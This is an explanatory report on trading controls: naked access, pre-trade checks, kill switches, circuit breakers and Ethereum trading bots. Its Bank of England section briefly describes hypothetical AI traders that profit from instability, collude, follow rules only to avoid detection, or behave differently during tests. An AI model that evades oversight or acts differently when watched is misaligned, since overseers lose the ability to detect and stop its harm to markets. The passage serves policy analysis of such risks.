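A trading firm that isn't a member of an exchange has to trade through a broker that is. Normally the broker's computers run pre-trade risk checks on each order, such as whether it exceeds a size limit or the customer's credit limit, before passing it on. Under an arrangement called naked access, the broker lent the customer the identifier that marks orders as the broker's own, and the customer sent orders straight to the exchange. The broker was still legally responsible for every trade, but it didn't screen the orders.

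The main attraction was speed. Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* gives typical delays from around 2009. An order sent through a broker in the ordinary way took four to eight milliseconds. A customer with a computer next to the exchange's could cut this to between 550 and 750 microseconds with the broker's checks, or between 250 and 350 without them. The checks took about 125 microseconds in total, at five to ten each, so they explain only part of the difference. But Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner of a race in London most often led by five to ten microseconds, so a single check could be enough to lose a race.

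Naked access was also cheaper, which helped the brokers that offered it win customers. Lee's firm, the consultancy Aite Group, estimated that naked access grew from 9% of US stock trading in 2005 to 38% in 2009 (Spicer, *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*). Direct access with the broker's checks grew only slightly, to about 12%.

Some of this growth reflects the spread of computer trading. Another consultancy, TABB Group, estimated that algorithms' share of US stock trading rose from 30% to about 70% over the same years. If all naked access was algorithmic, its share of algorithmic trading grew from about 30% to 54%. The two estimates may not be comparable, but they suggest that trading firms were moving toward naked access as well as becoming more numerous.

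Defenders of naked access told Lee's firm that customers typically ran sophisticated checks of their own, within limits agreed with the broker. But the customer controlled those checks and could loosen them when they interfered with its trading.

Competition for speed should weaken kill switches less than pre-trade checks, because a check delays every order, while a kill switch at the exchange needn't delay any until someone uses it. But naked access weakened kill switches too, because orders no longer passed through a system that the broker could turn off. Lime Brokerage (2009) explained in a letter to the SEC that to stop a customer's orders on Nasdaq, a broker had to log on to a website, find the orders and cancel them by hand. Lime estimated that this would take at least two minutes and more likely five. A program sending 100 orders a second would send another 12,000 in two minutes and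 30,000 in five.

The Chicago Fed describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who didn't work with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realize it was insolvent and call its clearing bank, which hadn't noticed either.

### Why the SEC ended naked access

In January 2010, four months before the Flash Crash, the SEC (2010) proposed to ban naked access. It adopted the ban in November, and from July 2011 brokers had to run automatic checks under their own control.

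The SEC (2010) was concerned that customers would send mistaken orders, exceed their credit or break trading rules, and that some brokers were relying on customers who said they had suitable controls. In *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting*, the agency's chairman, Schapiro (2010), objected to letting a customer "police itself". She said that an error could suddenly endanger the broker or other firms, and that the Flash Crash had shown how quickly trouble spreads between markets.

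A rule for everyone also reduces the advantage of skipping the checks. A broker that is alone in adding a 100-microsecond check makes its customers lose races to other brokers' customers, but the order of arrival stays the same if every broker adds the same check. But Flanagan (2011) reports in *Market Access Rule Debated* that Adam Afshar, the head of an automated investment firm, argued that the ban would let brokers trade faster than their customers.

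The ban didn't end the pressure to cut checks. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearinghouses and technology vendors. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did this to reduce delays. A few said they could start using a new strategy within minutes by adjusting old code. Some brokers advertised how quickly they checked orders, and others left the checking entirely to the exchanges.

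This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens controls, because the firms gave the reason themselves and had little to gain by admitting it. But the interviews covered a small group and don't show that the missing checks caused accidents. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, had experienced at least one runaway algorithm, as had two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange.

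### Goldman Sachs lifts its own blocks

On August 20, 2013, Goldman Sachs started using new software that matched its own options orders with those of its clients. Goldman's orders were supposed to stay inside the system unless they matched a client's order. A configuration error turned them into live orders with a price of $1 each, and Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to options exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015). Selling an option worth $10 a share for $1 would lose $900 on a standard contract for 100 shares.

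Goldman had automatic blocks that cut off outgoing options orders when messages became too frequent, but an employee lifted several of them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that the employee worked in the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems and believed the job included the authority to lift the blocks, and that nobody objected. Staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the case on the legal blog SEC Actions.

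Goldman stopped creating the orders before the opening and began to cancel them, but it could not cancel them all in time. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes. The firm could have lost $500 million, but the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, which reduced the loss to $38 million. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

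Another of Goldman's safeguards, a check on the price of each order, was much looser before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime limits would have caught thousands of the $1 orders.

The SEC criticized Goldman for failing to explain its policy on the blocks to the staff responsible for them. It didn't report that anyone had lifted the blocks to gain an advantage over competitors. The case shows how easily people can override an automatic stop, but it's weak evidence that competition makes them do so.

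### Merrill Lynch's harmless limits

Merrill Lynch kept its checks but set some limits so high that they rarely blocked anything. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the limit was 5 million shares per order, or roughly 63 days of trading. Merrill set limits as high as 25 million shares for some strategies, then cut them to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

The SEC found that Merrill's mistaken orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. A limit of 5 million shares would have allowed an order 13 times as large.

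The next month, a Merrill trader tried to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum in the last minute of the trading day. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck and sent another for 150,000 shares, with instructions to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, according to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), an announcement from ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at $87.56 or below. Between July 2011 and October 2014, Merrill asked exchanges to cancel mistaken trades more than 200 times.

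Senior managers of the business units chose many of the limits, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. A manager who sets a low limit gets complaints about every legitimate order it blocks. A high limit causes no trouble until there is an accident, and other traders may then bear much of the cost. These incentives could explain Merrill's choices, though carelessness could too. In its periodic reviews, the firm confirmed that the checks worked as intended but never considered whether the limits were low enough to be useful.

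Merrill paid $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges without admitting or denying the findings. By then the law required a check, and Merrill had one. Pressure to avoid delays and blocked orders can therefore still weaken controls after unchecked trading is banned, because a firm can nominally comply while setting limits too loose to be effective.

### Who pays for a stop and who benefits

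A firm might sensibly remove a check that is worth having for society. Suppose a check wrongly stops a trading firm's program ten times a year, and each false stop costs the firm $50,000 in lost profit. The check also prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $2 billion in total. The firm would run out of money after losing $400 million, and others would bear the rest. The check therefore costs the firm $500,000 a year and saves it an average of $400,000, but the average saving to society as a whole, including the firm, is $2 million a year.

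The false stops cost the firm 10 × $50,000 = $500,000 a year. The check saves the firm an expected loss of 0.1% × $400 million = $400,000, so the firm would be $100,000 a year better off without it. For society, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.1% × $2 billion = $2 million, four times what it costs the firm.

In general, a firm that cares only about its average profit keeps the check if

p × min(L, K) > n × c,

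where p is the yearly chance of an accident, L is the total loss, K is the most the firm can lose, n is the number of false stops a year and c is the cost of each one. The following table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row.

| Example | Yearly benefit to the firm | Yearly cost to the firm | Does the firm keep the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
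| Seven false stops instead of ten | $400,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| The firm can lose $600 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| The yearly chance of an accident is 0.2% | $800,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| The accident would cost $10 billion | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Four false stops, plus $300,000 in lost races | $400,000 | $500,000 | No |

Making the accident five times as expensive doesn't change the firm's incentives, because the firm would already have lost everything in the smaller accident. It still removes the check, even though the check is now worth $10 million a year to society.

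The last row adds the effect of competition. With only four false stops, the check costs $200,000, and the firm would keep it if that were the only cost. But the check also slows the firm's orders, so faster rivals win races worth $300,000 a year, which is enough to make the firm drop the check. Society loses little from the lost races, since the rivals gain most of what the firm loses. If every firm had to use an equally slow check, none would lose races because of it, and each would keep its check willingly.

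Bankruptcies would correct the problem very slowly, as they do with other strategies that usually look safe. If 100 firms removed the check in the original example, only about one would have an accident in ten years.

The example leaves out how exchanges handle mistaken trades. Cancellations and price adjustments may have spared Goldman as much as $462 million of a possible $500 million loss. A firm that expects such relief has less to gain from a check, although the accident still disrupts trading for everyone else.

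### Why many firms keep their checks

Many firms adopted checks before any rule required them. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs gave customers direct access only with checks, while smaller brokers such as Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial offered access without them, known as naked access. Goldman also supported regulation, and said in *"Naked" Sponsored Access* that no customer could reach an exchange without first going through its risk systems. The Japanese bank Nomura also refused to offer naked access, and one of its executives compared the practice to leaving your door unlocked because you trust your neighbor.

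This fits the example, because a large bank has more to lose in an accident than a small broker. But these firms also stood to gain from a ban on their competitors' cheaper product, as did Lime Brokerage, which sold checked access to automated traders. In a letter (Lime Brokerage, 2008), its chairman admitted to being in the "rather unusual position" of asking the SEC for more regulation.

A firm may also have a check because someone else insists on it. A clearing broker has to cover its customers' losses if they can't pay, so it has reason to limit their trading. Some clearing brokers make customers connect through the brokers' servers, while others inspect the limits on customers' computers or set limits at the exchange. Suppose the clearing broker in the original example would bear the next $1 billion of losses after the trading firm bears the first $400 million. The broker's expected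 loss without the check would be $1 million a year. It could offer the trading firm a $200,000 discount to keep the check, and both would be better off.

Such bargains fail if another broker underestimates the danger and offers the discount without the check, or if nobody can see the whole risk. The Chicago Fed found that some trading firms used several clearing brokers, so no single broker knew their total position. Market participants at every level told its researchers that they looked to regulators to set standards and monitor compliance.

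Better technology has made checks faster. In March 2010, two months after the SEC proposed its ban, Lime Brokerage (2010) announced a service that completed its checks in under ten microseconds, compared with Lee's industry average of about 125. If this marketing claim is accurate, most of the delay was avoidable. Lime presented the service as a response to the coming ban, so regulation seems to have encouraged brokers to compete by speeding up their checks rather than by omitting them. But even ten microseconds can decide a race, and the Chicago Fed warned that brokers might still loosen their checks to save time.

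Accidents at other firms also give managers a reason to keep their controls. After Knight's runaway program in August 2012, the retail brokers TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade stopped sending it orders for a time. A firm that expects to lose customers after an accident has more at stake than its present capital. In the example, another $200 million in the value of future profits would be enough for the firm to keep the check. Nobody can count the accidents that Knight's experience prevented, but it evidently didn't make every firm careful. Merrill's disruptions began within months of Knight's collapse and continued for well over a year, and Goldman's staff lifted their blocks about a year after the collapse.

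## What do kill-switch rules require, and how well do they work?

Pre-trade checks can stop bad orders before they reach the exchange, but some get through. A person or another system then has to stop the program that sent them. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK require firms and exchanges to be able to do this at several points between the program and the market.

### Five places to stop a program

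Suppose a small trading firm's program holds 100,000 shares worth $50 each and has bids in the order book for another 20,000. A fault then makes it keep buying.

| Where the stop is | Who or what triggers it | The bids for 20,000 shares | The 100,000 shares it owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own limits | A preset loss or position | Cancelled, if the code includes this step | Kept or sold, depending on the code |
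| The firm's kill switch | The firm's staff or a separate risk system | Cancelled | Kept |
| The broker's controls | The broker's staff or a credit limit | Cancelled, if the broker's system allows it | Kept, though the broker may sell them if the firm can't pay |
| The exchange's kill switch | The exchange, sometimes at the request of the firm or a regulator | Cancelled | Kept, unless the exchange cancels the trades |
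| A market-wide pause | A large fall in a stock index | Left in the book or cancelled, depending on the exchange | Kept, and nobody can sell them until trading resumes |

A limit in the program's own code can act within microseconds, but a fault in the program may also disable the limit. Knight's router had lost the counter that would have stopped it. The exchange's switch doesn't depend on the firm's equipment, but the exchange may not know which orders are mistakes, as the Shanghai exchange found with Everbright. The largest firms also have fewer layers of control than the table suggests. Knight, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch were brokers themselves, so no outside broker stood between their programs and the exchange.

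A kill switch usually leaves the firm's position unchanged, and can make it riskier. Suppose a program has just bought $5 million of shares and has a standing order to sell $5 million of index futures, which would protect the firm if the market fell. The kill switch cancels that order. If the market then falls 2%, the firm loses about $100,000 that the futures would have covered. A switch that can cancel only one program's orders makes it easier for staff to act, because they don't have to cancel every program's hedges to stop one faulty program.

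### US stocks: checks that the broker controls

The main US rule for stocks is Rule 15c3-5, which ended naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system (a private trading venue), or let customers do so. These brokers must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure. The SEC's definition of market access covers any exchange member, so a broker that trades only for itself must comply too.

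The controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but a credit limit can work like one because once a customer or trading desk reaches it, no further orders go through. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a firm-wide block at $50 million would have stopped the router after 20 seconds. If Knight had lost the same share of those positions as it actually did, the accident would have cost about $3.5 million instead of $460 million.

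The broker must manage the controls itself, with a narrow exception. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a customer only if the customer is also a broker, is better placed to apply them and isn't trading for its own account. The last condition excludes proprietary trading firms, which had the most to gain from skipping checks. This guidance has less authority than the rule, because the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes it as the views of staff, which the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved.

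Each broker's chief executive must also sign a certificate about the controls every year. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certificate. The SEC faulted Knight's certificate because it stated that the firm had processes for maintaining and testing its controls, but not that the controls complied with the rule.

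### The EU and UK: an explicit kill switch

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) explicitly requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, and has applied since January 2018. Under Article 12, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on every venue where it trades. This includes orders from its individual traders, trading desks and clients.

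The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knight's staff lacked this kind of information because the account where the positions appeared held trades from several sources. A firm that has this information can stop one algorithm and leave its hedges in place.

But Article 12 doesn't require the switch to block new orders. Suppose a faulty program sends 100 orders a second, and each waits half a second before it trades. About 50 orders are waiting at any moment. If the firm cancels all of them, another 50 will be waiting half a second later. At Knight, a switch that only cancelled waiting orders would have been nearly useless. It would have worked much better at Everbright, where the software had finished creating orders and about 16 billion of the 23.4 billion yuan of orders had not yet traded.

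Other articles of the regulation fill part of this gap. Article 14 requires plans for shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders and positions it leaves behind, and firms must be able to shut it down without causing disorderly trading. Article 15 requires a counter on each strategy. After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This self-halt, which the law imposes on every firm, closely resembles the counter that Knight moved in 2005 and never retested. Where such a rule applies, we cannot infer from the presence of self-halts whether competition favored them.

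The European Commission also wanted separate controls for separate risks: checks before an order leaves the firm, real-time alerts during trading, and later checks on the firm's overall exposure. Firms must generate real-time alerts within five seconds, which would have been too slow for Everbright, whose software created all its orders in two seconds. Citigroup's alerts appeared almost as quickly as the rule requires, but nobody acted on them.

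It is less clear how convenient the switch has to be. In 2017, someone asked ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, whether a firm had to connect its systems so that a single button could cancel every order in every kind of asset. ESMA replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to cancel any or all orders on any or all venues immediately. The number of buttons matters mainly because of the time they take. If an employee needs 20 seconds to stop each of six separate systems, the last one keeps trading for two minutes.

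The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill switch. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders in three situations: the member asks because a technical fault stops it from doing so itself, the order book contains mistaken duplicate orders, or the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading access. The exchange must also be able to cancel completed trades if its trading system or its safeguards against volatility malfunction. A rule like this removes some of the legal doubt that held back the Shanghai exchange in 2013.

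The UK kept both regulations when it left the EU. Its version of the chapter on trading systems, last updated in October 2025, still requires firms, in the European Commission's original wording, to set out how they will develop and test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it.

### US futures: from detailed rules to principles

In November 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures, proposed Regulation AT, which was closer to the European approach. It would have required trading firms, clearing firms and exchanges each to have pre-trade checks and a way to cancel orders, so that a fault at one of them wouldn't disable the controls at the others. The industry objected most strongly to a provision that would have let the agency inspect firms' source code without a subpoena.

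The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, must apply pre-trade checks to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles don't require trading firms to have a kill switch.

This leaves the choice of controls to exchanges, which know their own systems and can change them faster than a regulator can amend a rule. But exchanges earn fees from trading, so they lose money when a strict control stops a program that is working properly. Under the detailed approach, a firm can satisfy every item on a list and still have no effective stop, as Merrill Lynch's size limits showed.

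### Where to set the threshold

Any automatic stop needs a threshold, and every threshold will sometimes stop a working program or miss a faulty one. Suppose a program's daily profit is normally distributed, with a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of $100,000. A daily loss limit of $200,000 would stop it on about six trading days a year when nothing was wrong. A limit of $300,000 would do so about once in three years, but a faulty program could lose another $100,000 before it stopped.

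If market volatility triples, the standard deviation rises to $300,000, and the higher limit stops the healthy program on about one day in six. Other firms' programs are likely to reach their limits on the same days. Sensible halts deepened the Flash Crash in this way. Managers may respond by raising the limit, as Citigroup did in March 2020.

A limit that rises and falls automatically with volatility would be loosest in a turbulent market, when a fault can do the most damage. It may be better to measure something that volatility affects less, such as the number of trades per customer order. Knight's faulty code made almost 19,000 trades for each customer order. No ordinary market day produces a ratio like that, so a check on it could have had a generous limit and still caught the fault almost at once.

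### Do the switches work when someone needs them?

The enforcement cases are discouraging. Rule 15c3-5 had applied for a year when Knight lost control of its router, and Goldman's and Merrill's accidents came later. Citigroup's London desk was subject to the UK's version of Article 12, but its trader needed several attempts to cancel the order in 2022.

These cases can't show how often the switches fail, because regulators investigate accidents and rarely hear about programs that someone stopped quickly, and nobody publishes a count of successful stops. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of trading firms' algorithmic controls that looked beyond accidents. It found that the firms had improved since a 2018 review, but some kept poor records of their testing, and some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the people who built it.

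At Citigroup, about 11 of the 14 minutes passed before the trader knew there was anything to stop, so a perfect switch would have saved only about three minutes. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router but were busy looking for the fault. Requiring a faster switch does little about either problem, but a rule about who may use the switch and how much evidence they need might have helped at Knight.

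A firm can only find out whether its kill switch works by using it. Article 12 requires immediate cancellation but not drills, and a switch that nobody has pressed for years may depend on a server that has since been replaced. Such a switch would satisfy Carey and Everitt's weaker definition of obedience, which covers only the stop requests that actually occur. Drills in a live market make cancelled orders lose their place in the queue, but a firm could limit this loss by testing one strategy at a time near the end of the day. In each drill, it could record how long the exchange keeps receiving orders after someone presses the button.

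### Do market-wide pauses attract a crash?

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all buyers and sellers, as the five-second pause in the Flash Crash did, so it can be triggered without identifying a faulty program. In the US, trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day.

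A trading halt may also give people a reason to sell sooner. Suppose an index is down 4% and trading will stop for the day if it falls 5%. An investor who had planned to sell in the afternoon might not get the chance, so they sell now. Their sale brings the index closer to 5%, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to do the same. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam (1994) modeled it formally in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*.

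China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Its new breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On January 4, the breaker's first day, the index was down 5% early in the afternoon. It was down 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. On January 7, the fall from 5% to 7% took about two minutes of trading, and the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days, and acknowledged a magnet effect.

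The speed of the second fall fits the theory well. Only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. But investors also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to the breaker, since the yuan was falling, economic news was poor, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen on those two days without the breaker.

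Larger samples have produced conflicting results. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied Taiwanese stocks, which could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to an auction lasting a few minutes. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) supports the magnet effect with a theoretical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile and so raises the chance that they reach its threshold.

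The length of the interruption may explain much of the disagreement. An investor who expects to trade again in five minutes loses little by waiting, but one who may be shut out until the next day has to act. In March 2020, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% pause four times but never fell 13% in a day, even on March 16, when it closed down about 12%. This is consistent with the explanation, though four days are too few to settle much.

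Short pauses cause a different problem when they apply to one security at a time. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted 471 stocks and funds a total of 1,278 times. A fund's market makers need current prices for the stocks it owns, and many of those stocks were not trading. Some therefore widened their quotes or withdrew, which pushed the funds' prices further from the value of their holdings and set off more halts.

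### The Bank of England on stopping AI traders

These rules assume that someone can recognize a malfunction, either by setting a threshold in advance or by noticing it as it happens. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) explained why this may be harder with neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Hall was then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system.

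Hall recalled an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, yet a neural network confidently classified it as a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might likewise switch a trading network from buying to heavy selling, and a person watching would find it extremely hard to tell whether the network had made an error or responded to something real. Extensive training can reduce the problem, but Hall didn't expect it to disappear. He concluded that trading networks need both internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch.

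Loss limits would also fail to stop a second kind of program that Hall imagined, one that studies other traders' behavior, learns that instability is profitable and so makes shocks worse. Nothing would reveal this on an ordinary day, and in a crash the program would be making money, so it would not trigger a loss limit. Virtu's practice of freezing strategies with unexpected gains as well as losses might catch such a program, if the firm were willing to interrupt its most profitable strategy of the year. Hall proposed looking for this behavior beforehand with stress tests designed by an adversary, and checking whether the program is disposed to follow the rules or only to avoid detection.

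In Hall's argument, competition works through capital, which moves toward whatever performs best. In a long calm period, programs that outperform people would attract more capital, and the people would leave the market. Hall had seen this happen in fast trading on economic news. Once firms agree on the best design, they have little reason to fund a different one. If a stop then removed the dominant programs, there might be few human traders left to replace them.

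Hall was describing a possible future, and told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was running simulations that include herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

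In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Breeden observed that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but said this could change quickly. Breeden also said that keeping a person involved in every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

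Such a stop could halt everyone, as today's circuit breakers do, without anyone needing to know who is using AI. Or it could halt only the faulty model, but then the authorities would have to know which orders came from it. Article 12 requires firms to trace an order to an algorithm and a trader, but not to the company that supplied the underlying model, so ten firms that rely on the same model would look like ten separate algorithms.

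Stopping only the AI traders could also make a crash worse. In the earlier example of ten market makers, a sale of 3,000 contracts used up only three price levels if all ten kept quoting. If eight of them run on the faulty model and the authorities switch it off, the other two together buy only 200 contracts at each level, and the same sale uses up 15 levels. To prevent this, the authorities would have to stop the investor as well, which would amount to an ordinary pause.

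The Bank's warnings became more pointed in November 2026. Hall returned to the subject on November 11 in *Principals and Agents*, which the Bank of England lists as a speech to a quantitative finance workshop. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control agents, both individually and in interacting groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee also considered what might happen if agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

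The Bank of England is now working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding in simulated markets. Breeden suggested that the same work could test whether a market-wide stop is needed. Researchers could then try different thresholds without closing a real market, which China had to do. The results will be reliable only if agents behave in the simulation as they would with real money, and Breeden noted evidence that some AI models behave differently during tests.

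## What happens where a trading bot has no off switch?

Kill-switch rules rely on an intermediary between a trading program and the market, such as a broker that can block the program's orders or an exchange that can cancel them. A public blockchain like Ethereum is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in sync, and anyone can add to it for a fee. Unlike Binance and the other exchanges that closed traders' positions in October 2025, Ethereum has no company in charge that could suspend a trader or reverse a trade.

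Ethereum also runs programs called smart contracts. *Smart contract*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines these as programs that automatically carry out all or part of a contract. But on Ethereum, people use the term for almost any program stored on the blockchain. One common type is an automated exchange, which holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula.

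### Trading around other people's orders

A new transaction on Ethereum usually waits in a public queue. About every 12 seconds, one of the network's computers takes transactions from the queue, puts them in order and adds them to the blockchain as a block. Anyone can read the queue, so a bot can see other people's pending trades and place its own around them.

Suppose an automated exchange holds 100,000 tokens and $100,000, and its formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. A customer who buys 1,000 tokens would pay about $1,010. If a bot sees the order and buys 1,000 tokens first, the bot pays about $1,010 and the customer then pays about $1,031. The bot then sells its tokens back to the exchange for about $1,031. Traders call this a sandwich, and it earns the bot about $21 before fees, all at the customer's expense.

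Several bots may notice the same customer. On a stock exchange they would compete on speed, but on Ethereum they can also bid for an earlier place in the block by offering higher fees. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) modeled these contests as auctions and introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit available from ordering transactions. Miners assembled Ethereum's blocks until validators replaced them in 2022. If two bots each expect to gain $21, each has a reason to keep bidding until the fee is close to $21, so most of the profit goes to the miner.

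Some bots can profit from a trade without understanding it. In Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020), Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos describe bots that test-run other people's pending transactions. If a transaction would make money, the bot sends a copy that pays the bot instead.

Robinson encountered such a bot while trying to return about $12,000 of tokens that someone had accidentally sent to a contract of the automated exchange Uniswap. Anyone could have withdrawn the tokens, but nobody had in about eight hours. Robinson and several engineers hid the withdrawal inside custom contracts and split it into two transactions, so that the second would fail if a bot tested it alone. Both were supposed to enter the same block, but the second slipped into a later one. Someone else took the money within seconds of the second transaction appearing in the queue.

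### Traps for bots

A bot that copies any profitable trade is easy to bait. For example, another trader can create a token that the bot can buy but not sell. The common defenses clearly address this danger, but operators keep their code secret, so it's hard to know how many added them only after losing money to a trap.

One safeguard is to simulate each trade on the bot's own copy of the blockchain and send it only if the simulation makes money. The bot can also build this check into the trade itself, because Ethereum carries out either every step of a transaction or none of them. If the bot buys and resells a token within one transaction, its contract can compare the balance before and after and cancel both steps if it has lost money, so that the bot loses only the fee. A market maker on a stock exchange can't undo a bad purchase this way.

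The check can't fully protect a bot attempting a sandwich, because the bot buys in one transaction before the customer's trade and sells in another after it. If the sale fails, the purchase still stands. Simulation can't fully protect the bot either, because the blockchain may change before the real transaction runs.

Operators can also check who and what a bot trades with. They might allow only tokens whose code someone has inspected, or contracts with a long record of normal trades. Like a cap on how much of the order book a program counts, this makes the bot miss some genuine opportunities.

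The remaining defense is secrecy. Robinson and Konstantopoulos recommend sending a transaction directly to a miner so that other bots never see it in the queue. Private channels later became important enough that *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) studied the profits made in them. But using one requires trusting the people and software that handle the bot's transactions.

In April 2023, trading bots on Ethereum lost about $25 million in 12 seconds. Prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of luring the bots into a trap by exploiting a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use. The defense argued that this was a legitimate trading strategy. A jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency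 heist case*. She ruled that prosecutors hadn't shown any material misrepresentation by the brothers, and noted that they hadn't traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She didn't decide whether their conduct was right or broke some other law.

The case is weak evidence of how much bots lose to traps overall, since a $500 loss to a bad token rarely ends up in court, but it illustrates how few remedies owners have. Exchanges spared Goldman Sachs most of its possible loss by cancelling or repricing its mistaken trades, but the bots' owners had no exchange to ask. Traders who bear their losses in full have a stronger reason to write defensive code, and those who don't write it should go broke sooner. This favors bots that defend against other traders, but it gives bots no advantage in resisting their own operators.

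### What an operator can and can't stop

A trading bot on Ethereum usually has two parts. An ordinary program on the operator's server reads the queue and decides what to trade, while a smart contract on the blockchain carries out the trades. The operator can stop the first part by switching off the server. The contract then sits idle, because it does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction. The operator can also write the contract so that it accepts commands only from the operator's account, as Robinson's team did. Transactions the bot sent before the shutdown may still go through.

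A contract that serves the public is harder to stop. Anyone could use the Uniswap contract that held the $12,000, and nobody could freeze it while the owner recovered the tokens. Switching off its developers' computers wouldn't have helped, because the whole network runs the contract.

*The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"* (Seneviratne, 2024) compares ways of stopping contracts on several blockchains. Ethereum has no kill switch outside the contract, so developers have to build one into the contract's code. They usually give control of it to whoever holds a secret digital key.

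| Function | What it does | What a thief with the key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Turns off sensitive operations until someone turns them back on | Freeze users' money |
| Upgrade | Replaces the code that handles users' requests | Install code that takes the money |
| Self-destruct | Removes the contract and sends its remaining currency to a chosen address | Send that currency to themselves |

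Ethereum restricted the last function in March 2024, so it now usually empties a contract without removing its code.

A contract with none of these functions keeps working for as long as Ethereum does. But each step of computation costs a fee, and the contract stops when it has used up the amount the sender allowed for that transaction. A faulty loop therefore can't keep running as Knight's router did, although the next user may start it again.

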